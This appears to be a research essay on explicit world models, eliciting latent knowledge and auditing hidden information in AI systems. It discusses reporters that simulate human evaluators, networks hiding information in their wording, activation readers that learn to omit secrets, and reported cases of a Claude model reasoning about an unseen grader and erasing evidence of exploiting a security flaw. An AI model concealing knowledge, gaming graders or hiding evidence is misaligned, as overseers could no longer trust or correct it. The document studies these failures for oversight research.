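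If the belief is exact, $I(B;W)$ is as large as the agent's observations allow, and a side path would not help an agent that already acts optimally. The plant's stated belief is exact only relative to its own model. That model has no variable for the cabinet door, so two histories that differ only in the door lead to the same stated belief, although they should lead to different actions.

A sufficient belief also has to cover combinations of facts. Suppose the monitor displays a 10% chance of a fault in each of two gauges. If the faults are independent, both gauges are faulty 1% of the time. If the gauges only fail together, because they share a power supply, both are faulty 10% of the time. The monitor displays the same numbers in both cases, but using one gauge to check the other makes sense only if the faults are independent.

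### What has to hold

For the stated belief to limit the system in the way an operator would expect, four conditions have to hold.

- **There is no side path.** A wire from the encoder's inner layer to the query network is an obvious one. Others are easier to overlook, such as a recurrent memory that the controller reads, or a log file that the planner can open.
- **The code carries only its declared meaning.** Leakage doesn't break the inequality, because whatever is in the decimals counts towards $I(B;W)$. But the operator who reads "vapour: 0.84" then sees much less in $B$ than the controller does.
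- **Proposals and queries depend only on the stated belief, or the model accounts for how the networks chose them.** If a proposal network watches the raw video and suggests tampering only when the cabinet door is open, a stated probability of exactly zero tells the controller that the door is closed. A query is itself an action, so a query network that reads the video has a side path. Its choices also distort later beliefs unless they are ignorable.
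- **The controller's weights contain no knowledge of the world.** The controller is whatever turns the stated belief into an action, and training may have taught it things that the explicit model doesn't include.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because cutting wires doesn't help.

### What the controller learned in training

In the case of the relief valve that sticks in freezing weather, the controller's only input is the stated belief, which puts the outdoor temperature at −8 °C and the chance that the valve will open at 99.9%. But in the controller's training records the valve stuck on one freezing night in five, so the controller keeps the pressure low even though the screen indicates no need to.

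This doesn't violate the inequality, because $I(B;W)$ measures what someone could infer from the numbers in $B$ if she knew exactly how they relate to the real plant. One of those numbers is the temperature, which carries information about the valve. The controller infers the valve's state correctly from the temperature, even though the explicit model infers it incorrectly. So a limit on information doesn't guarantee that the system is consistent with its stated probabilities.

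More generally, the inequality covers facts that change from case to case and reach the system through its present input. It doesn't cover lasting facts, such as how this type of valve behaves in frost. If $F$ is a fact of this kind and $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, the most that one can say is

$$I(A;F)\le I(B,\theta;F)$$

A network with billions of weights can store so much that this hardly limits it. In Chalmers's terms, the controller has a dispositional belief about frost, which becomes active when a low temperature appears in $B$.

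Designers can avoid this by not training the controller on data from the world. They can write down how good each outcome is and have a program choose the action with the highest expected value under the stated belief. Or they can train the controller only on simulations from the explicit model, which can't teach it any facts about valves that the model lacks. A language model can't meet the condition either way, because it learned about the world from text before anyone connected it to a belief.

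### Acting on information and containing it

The claim that the stated belief limits what the system can act on is easy to confuse with the claim that it limits what the system contains.

The stated belief can limit what the whole system uses even when a network inside it holds more information. Suppose the engineers remove the connection between the encoder and the query network, and the code has no other route around the stated belief. The monitor can no longer act on the open cabinet door, but the encoder still tracks it. Given the stated belief $B$, the inner layer's activations $E$ share no information with the monitor's actions $A$, so $I(A;E\mid B)=0$, but they still carry information about the world $W$, so $I(E;W\mid B)>0$.

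The second claim will usually be false. The declared code is computed from the encoder's inner layer, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the current frame than that layer does, and it will nearly always contain less.

A limit on actions is valuable to an operator who worries about covert steering, even if the encoder contains more information than the stated belief. It does little for an operator who wants to be told about tampering. The encoder also keeps its information about the door, so the system can use it again if an engineer later reconnects the query network to improve its performance.

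Language models provide evidence that a system can contain information without acting on it, even when no designer has restricted its use. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b on a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid. In three cases the paper describes, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway. The paper also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 times it switched from a best move to a worse one, all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct. Some failures to act on information are therefore poor decisions, and an auditor shouldn't take them as a sign that a designer's restriction is working.

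### Predicting actions from the stated belief

To check whether a system acts only through its stated belief, an auditor can try to predict its actions from that belief and then see whether the raw input improves the prediction. This is conditional probing with the action as the target:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to A\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B,X)$$

Suppose a predictor given only the stated belief leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about where the inspector goes, and one also given the camera frames leaves 0.35 bits. The difference of 0.25 bits is evidence of a side path. Deliberate randomness in the monitor's choices doesn't produce false evidence of one, because it limits both predictors equally.

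The model of disaster evacuations by Chen, Cova and colleagues has the form this test needs. It uses the probabilities of named beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", to predict whether people wait, prepare or leave, with no direct route from observations to actions. But nobody recorded those beliefs as people held them, so the researchers' network infers them. In training, the network receives the action as well as the observation, so the inferred beliefs can include any information that helps predict the action. An auditor has to use the beliefs the system stated, rather than inferred ones, or the test will be too easy to pass.

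The prediction test can't detect knowledge in the controller's weights. The frost-wary controller would pass perfectly, because its actions depend only on $B$. A second measure, which Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap, can catch it. It is the expected value that an action gives up compared with the best action under the same belief:

$$R=\max_{a'}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim B}\big[v(s,a')\big]-\mathbb E_{s\sim B}\big[v(s,a)\big]$$

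Here $v(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If we measure an inspection's value by the information it yields, sending the inspector to the cabinet instead of the valve loses at least 0.33 bits.

Okcu and colleagues had no stated belief to use, so they estimated the model's belief with probes and inferred its values from its choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimate of the state became less precise after reasoning, so a better estimate probably doesn't explain the smaller gap. The inferred values are a weak point, because they predicted only 45% of the model's moves on new states after reasoning. An explicit system with written values would avoid that problem, but a large gap would still show only that the action doesn't follow from the belief. The cause could be hidden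 knowledge or a bad controller.

### Swapping parts and cutting connections

An auditor can also give the controller the stated belief from one alarm and the raw input from another. If only the belief affects the controller's action, the controller should act as it would for the alarm that the belief came from.

Okcu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with written reasoning. They combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the model's reasoning from a different decision, then forced the model to choose a move. The move that matched the transplanted reasoning got an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that matched the grid got 13% to 17%. So the reasoning influenced the choice far more than the grid did.

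Transplanting activations was much less effective. At a place in the network where a probe could read how decided the model was, pushing the activations towards a particular move succeeded 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all of one layer's activations over the last twelve tokens (pieces of text) changed the move to the intended one in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might have worked. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the system doesn't use a path.

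The auditor can test a different condition by replacing a whole component, such as swapping the encoder for one that a separate team trained to fill in the same declared fields. The monitor's conclusions should then change only where the two encoders disagree about those fields. If the conclusions change much more than that, the rest of the system was relying on information outside those fields. Replacing the proposal network shouldn't change the conclusions at all if the system takes enough draws, so a change suggests that either the old or the new proposal network is leaving out explanations.

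The most direct test is to cut a suspected side path and run the system again. If performance drops, the path was probably carrying useful information, but if nothing changes, the same information may be arriving by another route. The auditor should repeat the test after any retraining, because the networks may learn to send the lost information through the decimals of the code.

### Language agents that act through a written belief

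The agents of Lidayan and colleagues follow a strict version of this design. At each step, a language model first updates a written belief, using the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the result. The model then chooses its next action from only the instructions and the new belief, without access to the earlier history or the reasoning that produced the belief. In Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word, the next guess can draw only on the information about the secret word in the written belief. The model can still use its knowledge of English vocabulary, which is in its weights.

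Lidayan and colleagues tried this with three existing models on five tasks. Compared with the same models acting on the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the drop was large, agents that wrote beliefs but could still see the history generally did better than the belief-only agents, so the loss seems to come from removing the history and not from writing beliefs. Often a model had left something out or recorded it wrongly, for example by assuming that a code couldn't contain repeated characters. The mistake then persisted because the model no longer had the observations it needed to correct it.

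In 20 Questions and a game of guessing a city, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes went to the other extreme and copied every answer into its belief word for word, until the belief was longer than the history. A belief like this would easily pass a sufficiency test, but it doesn't limit what the system can use, because it contains everything the model has observed.

Later work trained agents to write better beliefs, or added components to check them.

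| Agents | Task and measure | Acting on full history | Acting on a written belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidayan and colleagues | Finding a combination, wrong guesses | 9.7 | 10.8, or 9.0 with belief grading |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Programming with a simulated user, tests passed | 51.9% | 45.5%, or 47.9% with belief grading |
| Singh and colleagues | Three text games, success rate | 74.0% | 79.3% |
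| Luo and colleagues | Household tasks, success rate | 62.7% | 88.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Diagnosing software faults, accuracy | 24.3% | 38.8% |

Belief grading, used in the first two rows, gives the model an extra reward for good beliefs during training. For the combination game, the grader checked whether the belief listed exactly the digits that were still possible, so it rewarded only what the belief openly stated. For the programming task, the grader rewarded a belief if it helped the same language model reconstruct the user's latest message. This is close to the pressure that taught CycleGAN's networks to hide photographs in maps, since the same model writes and reads the belief. Lidayan and colleagues found the beliefs they inspected in other tasks easy to interpret, but reading a belief wouldn't reveal a signal hidden in, say, the order of its items.

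Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trained two language models together, one to write beliefs and one to act. A belief is a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". The acting model also sees the latest observation, $O$, so only older information has to pass through the belief, and the limit becomes $I(A;W)\le I(B,O;W)$. Reducing the seven labels to two lowered the larger agent's average success rate from 79.3% to 65.3%, so the degrees of certainty seem to matter.

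When Singh and colleagues trained only the acting model and left the belief writer unchanged, the success rate fell to 56.7%. Joint training may have produced more accurate beliefs. It could also have taught the two models to share meanings that a human reader would miss, as it did in concept bottleneck models. Giving the jointly trained writer's beliefs to a different acting model, or to people, would help distinguish between these explanations.

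In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) didn't train their agents. A language model keeps a record of objects, their states and what remains to be done, and a checker compares each update with the evidence before the agent acts on it. With each of three language models, agents using this record did better on four benchmarks than agents acting on the raw history. The table shows the results for Qwen3.7-Plus. The gain was smaller when a model was already good at a task. For instance, GLM-5.3 went from 93.3% to 97.0% on household tasks.

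The comparison isn't quite fair, because the system used about five times as many tokens as the raw-history agent on the software faults. Without the checker, the Kimi-K3 agent did slightly worse on one benchmark than its raw-history version, scoring 67.4% against 69.7%. A written belief can match or beat the full history, but apparently only if the system uses extra computation to keep it accurate.

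An agent's history contains at least as much information as any belief computed from it, but a good belief helps an agent with limited computing power by giving it more usable information. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) goes too far in claiming that language agents lack a sufficient statistic of history and that no amount of reasoning over raw text can replace Bayesian updating. In Lidayan and colleagues' first experiments, models often made better use of the history than of their own summaries.

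### Self-driving cars with an object list and a side path

Designers who want the best performance may keep a side path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

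Waymo's networks pass information to each other mainly as embeddings, vectors of numbers that get their meaning from training. The system also produces a structured description of the objects in the scene, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses this description to check the system's output while the car is driving, to run simulations and to evaluate the driving afterwards. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) likewise lists objects together with sensor embeddings, and shows separate embeddings from the vision-language model.

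If the structured description is the stated belief $B$, the embeddings are a side path by design, and $I(A;X\mid B)$ is probably well above zero. An engineer who reads the object list can't conclude that only those objects affected what the car did. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lanes may look clear, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

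Even the entries for individual objects may hold information that their labels leave out. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's model learns how to represent each object, whereas older systems filled in attributes that programmers had chosen. Its author suspects that the method resembles one from a 2024 Waymo paper, in which each object gets a learned vector.

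This choice makes sense because a fixed list of attributes would leave out things that matter on the road. Waymo also reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but this is the company's own figure for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the embeddings contribute.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent validation layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says it does not use a pure end-to-end network, which would turn pixels directly into steering commands, because such a network could fail in ways that nobody can explain.

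A check like this limits the actions themselves, and only indirectly the information behind them. Suppose a validator judged paths from the object list alone and allowed $K$ of them at a given moment. The choice among these could still depend on anything in the embeddings, so

$$I(A;W)\le I(B;W)+\log_2 K$$

With eight permitted paths, the embeddings could contribute at most 3 bits of information to each decision. That matters little if all eight paths are safe. But if the object list leaves out a pedestrian whom the embeddings represent, the validator could approve a path through her. Her safety would then depend on how the path-generating network used the information in the embeddings.

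## How the problem of eliciting latent knowledge returns

When a self-driving car's embeddings represent a pedestrian but its object list omits her, the network's information about her is a small example of latent knowledge. To get her onto the list, engineers would need a way to ask the network what it has detected. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and looked for a training method that would make a network answer such questions honestly. They didn't find one that always works, and the difficulties they identified also apply to many of the learned networks around an explicit world model.

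### The vault and its reporter

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

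Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly get the video right without representing, in some form, what happens to the camera, so the network probably contains the information the owner needs.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would both do perfectly in training:

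- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
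|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake image | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like the top two rows, because people would mislabel cases like the third. If some wrong labels get in, training favours the simulator. For example, if people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, a perfect translator matches 990 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

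Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce a simulator. They reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, because they fear that methods suited to AI systems of human ability could fail soon after systems surpass that level. The developer of a less capable system might reasonably accept less assurance.

### Better labels and readable hypotheses

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what she did, so she can label cases that an observer would get wrong. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer checks for three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer will fail in training. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred will pass, but that reporter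 will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

AI assistants could help people learn that physics. Christiano and colleagues optimistically assume that such assistants are honest, and still find a counterexample, which they call "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments to their weights, may find knowledge far more efficiently than any process in which people understand each step. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may cost much less to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. If a developer can spend only a little more than the original system cost, people may never understand everything the predictor has learned.

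Imitative generalization is a reply to this counterexample. Christiano proposed an early form of it in 2020 as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes wrote about it in 2021. The idea is to use the efficient search to look for something people can read. Let $z$ be a proposed change to how people understand the world, and let $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ be the probability that people who had adopted $z$ would give to outcome $y$ after seeing $x$. The search looks for the change that would let people predict the data best:

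$$z^*=\arg\max_z\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

Nobody could ask people about every possible $z$, so a network learns to predict what they would say. Once the search has found $z^*$, people use it to label cases they couldn't judge before.

The counterexample to imitative generalization is ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The search rewards good predictions of the video, and the $z$ that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then use $z$ to predict what the camera will show, but not to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

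Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as hopeless. They imagine aliens handing humanity the code of a simulation in which we live. Discovering that code through science might take tens of thousands of years, but once we had it, we might need only a few years to find the people and chairs in it. But they lack a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model they might receive.

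Building an explicit world model relies on much the same assumption as imitative generalization, that a search restricted to readable models will find enough. The science counterexample suggests that knowledge this search misses is likely to end up in the networks around the explicit model, because they learn by gradient descent from the same cameras and records.

Other proposals keep the same training data and penalise simulators for how they work. One penalises reporters with more parameters, since a simulator might need more than a translator to model human reasoning. This could fail as the predictor grows, because translation may become more complicated while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Another proposal penalises reporters that need the predictor's finished video, since a translator could answer as soon as the predictor has determined where the diamond is.

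This fails when the thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Disabling the camera settles what people will believe before it is certain what will happen to the diamond, so the simulator can answer earlier than the translator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about combining a penalty on computation time with checks for inconsistency across many inputs.

### Three gaps in an explicit model

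An explicit model can make the reporter unnecessary only if its variables have the correct names and no important knowledge is stored outside it. The plant's operator could then look up the probability that someone tampered with the sensor. In the main test case used by Christiano and colleagues, the predictor already uses an explicit probabilistic model. It is a Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities that link each one to its direct causes. The owner still can't use it, because nobody knows which nodes correspond to the diamond.

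In the plant, some of the latent knowledge is in the encoder, whose inner layer tracks the open cabinet door. If engineers attached a reporter to that layer, they would have to train it on the investigators' conclusions, as they would a probe. A reporter that predicts what investigators would write fits those conclusions at least as well as one that reads the signs of tampering.

Knowledge may also exist only in the choice of proposals and queries. At the valve with the stained pipe, an auditor can learn that the query network has information about leaks by comparing its chosen inspections with random ones, but can't learn from this that the information concerns a stain. For that, the auditor needs some kind of reporter for the query network, which may contain no representation of a leak to translate. A network trained to explain the choices in words could then get good ratings for any explanation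 that engineers find plausible.

The third gap is in the explicit model itself, where a variable's actual meaning may differ from its name.

### When a variable stops meaning what its name says

Accurate predictions do not fix what a latent variable means. A model with an unobserved cause $z$ gives an observation $x$ the probability

$$P(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z)$$

Swapping the names "pump fault" and "tampering" throughout the model changes neither the sum nor any prediction about what the cameras and gauges will show. Observations alone therefore can't determine which name belongs to which value of $z$. Something else has to connect the names to the world, such as labelled cases or likelihoods an engineer wrote by hand.

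Those connections can weaken when a model keeps learning. Suppose the plant's engineers let the model refit its probabilities to recent footage, and contractors then start cleaning pipes with steam. Of the next 100 alarms, 10 involve a valve leak and another 30 involve steam from cleaning. The model has no variable for cleaning, so it may fit the footage best by letting "valve leak" cover both. Its predictions of vapour improve, but it now gives "valve leak" an average probability of 40%, while an inspector would find a leak in only 10% of the alarms.

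Inspections would soon expose this drift, because an inspector can see whether a valve leaks. Drift is harder to notice when the only evidence about a variable comes from people's judgements. Suppose 50 alarms in 1,000 involve tampering and investigators recognise 30 of them, with no false accusations. A model fitted to their records will put the average probability of tampering at 3% rather than the true 5%, and it will pass every calibration check against those records. Its variable now represents whether investigators would record tampering, so the explicit model has become a human simulator even though its probabilities are visible.

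Staged tests offer some protection. Staff can tamper with sensors on randomly chosen days and keep their own log, so that engineers can check whether the variable responds. Engineers can repeat the test after every refit. But this is the same method the vault operator used, and it covers only the kinds of tampering that staff can think of.

### What the prize proposals add

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples published so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. The results describe a further counterexample for each main family of proposals. Several of these families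 resemble approaches that designers of explicit models might try.

The most popular idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's activations, since true statements ought to be useful. But a reporter can also hide information in its choice of words, much as CycleGAN's networks hid photographs in maps. Even if developers standardise the wording, the reporter can encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

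Another proposal is to train the predictor to use a model of human reasoning as a subroutine. The predictor translates its state into human terms, an inference engine reasons about it, and the predictor uses the result. The predictor could get useful work out of the engine by translating honestly, but it might get more by describing an imaginary room in which a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, so that the engine does the calculation. This example is far-fetched for the plant monitor, but if training rewards a network for the useful results it gets from an explicit model, the network need not give that model a true description of the plant.

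A third family of methods uses interventions, in which developers change the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer to one question, rerun the rest of the computation, and check whether the other answers still make sense. The Alignment Research Center notes that this works best when the predictor is a Bayes net. With an ordinary network, the reporter could detect the change, treat it as an instruction, and produce made-up answers that are consistent with each other.

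An explicit model with named variables makes it much easier to test whether a variable's meaning matches its name, because an engineer can set "tampering" to "yes" and see whether the model predicts cut seals and odd readings. This test would catch swapped variable names, but it probably wouldn't catch a "tampering" variable that means "investigators would record tampering", since nearly the same signs accompany both.

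Some entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges and extrapolating to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) follows a similar plan for language models. During training, the model is given information about how good the oversight is, over a range of levels. The aim is for it to give the answers in deployment that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Center had objected four years earlier that the simplest solution may be to model how the training data vary with the level of oversight. A model that did this would behave unpredictably at a level that never occurred in the data.

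### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the argument about the vault. The paper describes the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that also includes an agent's decisions and the score it receives. The agent answers questions about the values of variables, and an evaluator scores each answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it chooses the best available policy under all of them.

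Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the training conditions $\mathcal S$, but makes mistakes under at least one condition outside $\mathcal S$. The theorem states that a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $\mathcal S$ may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals. If $D$ is the agent's answer, $y^*$ the correct one and $E$ the evaluator's best guess, the goals are

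$$U=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D=y^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \tilde U=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D=E\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

1. During training $E$ always equals $y^*$, so exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals.
2. Some agent pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under all conditions. It gets the best possible score in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.
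3. Outside training there is a condition in which $E$ differs from $y^*$. There the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although it has the information to give the right one.

A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. In that case, under some additional technical conditions, every robustly capable agent is a simulator.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's world model has the same variables as the real environment, which rules out ontology mismatch, and that the agent is right about what it observes. They define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable. By this definition, a monitor that puts a pump fault at 45%, tampering at 40% and a valve leak at 15% can honestly answer "pump fault" without mentioning the other two, so an operator would want a stricter standard of honesty than the theorem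 uses.

The title overstates the result. The theorem is that a strategy "may" produce a simulator. It gives no indication of how likely this is, and it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. The theorem would therefore not apply if someone had a good argument that training favours translation, but finding such an argument was the original problem. The theorem does establish that perfect feedback in training is not enough.

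Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that the result covers feedback-based strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour. If a system has stated beliefs, developers can inspect those as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work, and do not say whether the theorem still applies when developers can inspect beliefs.

An explicit world model seems to avoid the problem in part. A procedure that rejects every message that disagrees with the stated belief treats an honest messenger differently from a simulator. But if the explicit model learns its probabilities from investigators' records, it is itself a system that answers questions about named variables, so the theorem applies to it. If engineers write the model by hand, no training strategy determines its beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The networks will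 then probably contain knowledge that the model lacks, and the theorem will apply to any reporter that engineers train to extract it.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Its designers have their own response to the problem.

### Reading activations directly

Many researchers have tried to elicit latent knowledge by reading a language model's activations. They usually plant a secret in the model and see whether their method recovers it.

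In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name, such as "Bob", appeared in the prompt. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes on these models' middle layers could often still read the correct knowledge, whatever the model answered. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both with ordinary prompting and with tools that read the model's internals.

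A probe tests for one thing that the auditor chose in advance. Newer tools use language models to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built one with a bottleneck. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers the question using only these concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer.

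Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In one test, they disguised requests for dangerous instructions as part of a dream, and the model complied. When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking the model itself, scored below 30%. In another test, the model received a "top-secret shortcut" that gave away the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked how it got the answer, its explanation tended to cite some clever trick instead. The decoder reported the shortcut far more often. It did better still with the bottleneck removed, so the concepts had lost some of the relevant information.

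The bottleneck also lets an auditor check a surprising answer from the decoder. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept associated with legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This supports the claim that the model represents legal concerns, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test why the model refused.

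A reader can learn to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) gave copies of Qwen3-8B secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained readers on the activations of different copies. They expected a reader trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". In the clearest case, readers trained on a model with the same secret named the word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for a reader trained on the original model. Probes could still find the word inside the readers trained on the same secret, so the information had reached them and they had learned not to output it.

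If plant engineers train a reporter on years of their own monitor's activations, the reporter could omit the very fact that was present throughout those years.

### Describing activations in English

Natural language autoencoders go further and describe activations without needing a question. One network, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into English text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover $h$ from the text. Training minimises the error

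$$\big\lVert h-\text{reconstruct}(\text{verbalize}(h))\big\rVert^2$$

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that auditors commonly use these tools on models before release. For example, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, auditors using them found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Another investigation concerned an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

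An auditor could not have got these leads from the output alone, but the training objective is nearly the same as in the most popular prize proposal, which rewarded a reporter for helping another AI guess the predictor's activations. It should therefore have the same weakness, because the text can help the reconstructor without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a safeguard. The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, and a penalty then keeps its wording close to that style. This discourages a private code but does not rule one out.

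*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that fits this concern. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirms that the reconstruction works, not that the descriptions are good.

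Performance on planted secrets is mixed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve models that had since learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. An auditor who reads the descriptions at many positions would see the word repeatedly, which may well be enough to arouse suspicion.

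### Planted secrets and unknown ones

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. The training left traces strong enough for an automated investigator to identify what the models had been trained for, even from activations on unrelated text. The paper concludes that such models are unrealistic, because ordinary training on varied data would leave weaker, more scattered signals.

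Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied existing Chinese language models instead of planting secrets in a model. These models give false answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the truth. On 90 questions about such topics, several simple methods, including showing the model examples of truthful answers, drew out more of the truth. The models could also judge quite accurately whether their own answers were false, and probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well. No method removed all the false answers.

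This is better evidence than a planted word, but the researchers still knew what to look for. They took more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and counted how many the censored ones revealed. An auditor looking for something that no person or other model knows has no such list. She can't choose the question, label examples for a probe, or tell a correct description from a plausible but false one. The secrets so far have also had ordinary names, whereas in the case that worries Christiano and colleagues most, the network's concepts have no short translation.

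A success rate on planted secrets is therefore a poor guide to how many others remain. Suppose an auditor plants 20 facts in a network and her reader finds 18 of them, along with 9 that nobody planted. If the reader finds unplanted facts at the same rate as planted ones, the network holds about 10 unplanted facts and the reader has missed one. If it finds them at a quarter of that rate, the network holds about 40 and the reader has missed 31. The auditor would see the same results in both cases.

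## The Scientist AI design as a test case

Researchers have mostly looked for hidden knowledge in ordinary language models, which have no stated beliefs to compare with their activations. Scientist AI would have stated beliefs, because it would give a probability for any true-or-false statement about the world. Its developer is LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The design is still under development, so the evidence for it is mainly requirements and arguments. It is a useful test case because LawZero has directly tried to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

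### From a shift log to a released answer

Suppose a Scientist AI took over the chemical plant's monitoring and trained on its gauge readings, shift logs and investigators' reports. The first step, contextualization, sorts these records into two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. If an investigator wrote that the pump had failed, the dataset contains the fact that she wrote this. The system treats whether the pump failed as a latent variable to estimate.

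An explicit model that learns from investigators' conclusions can end up predicting those conclusions instead of the causes being investigated. Contextualization makes this less likely because it treats "someone tampered with the sensor" and "the investigators recorded tampering" as separate statements with separate probabilities. It also limits the effect of repetition. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

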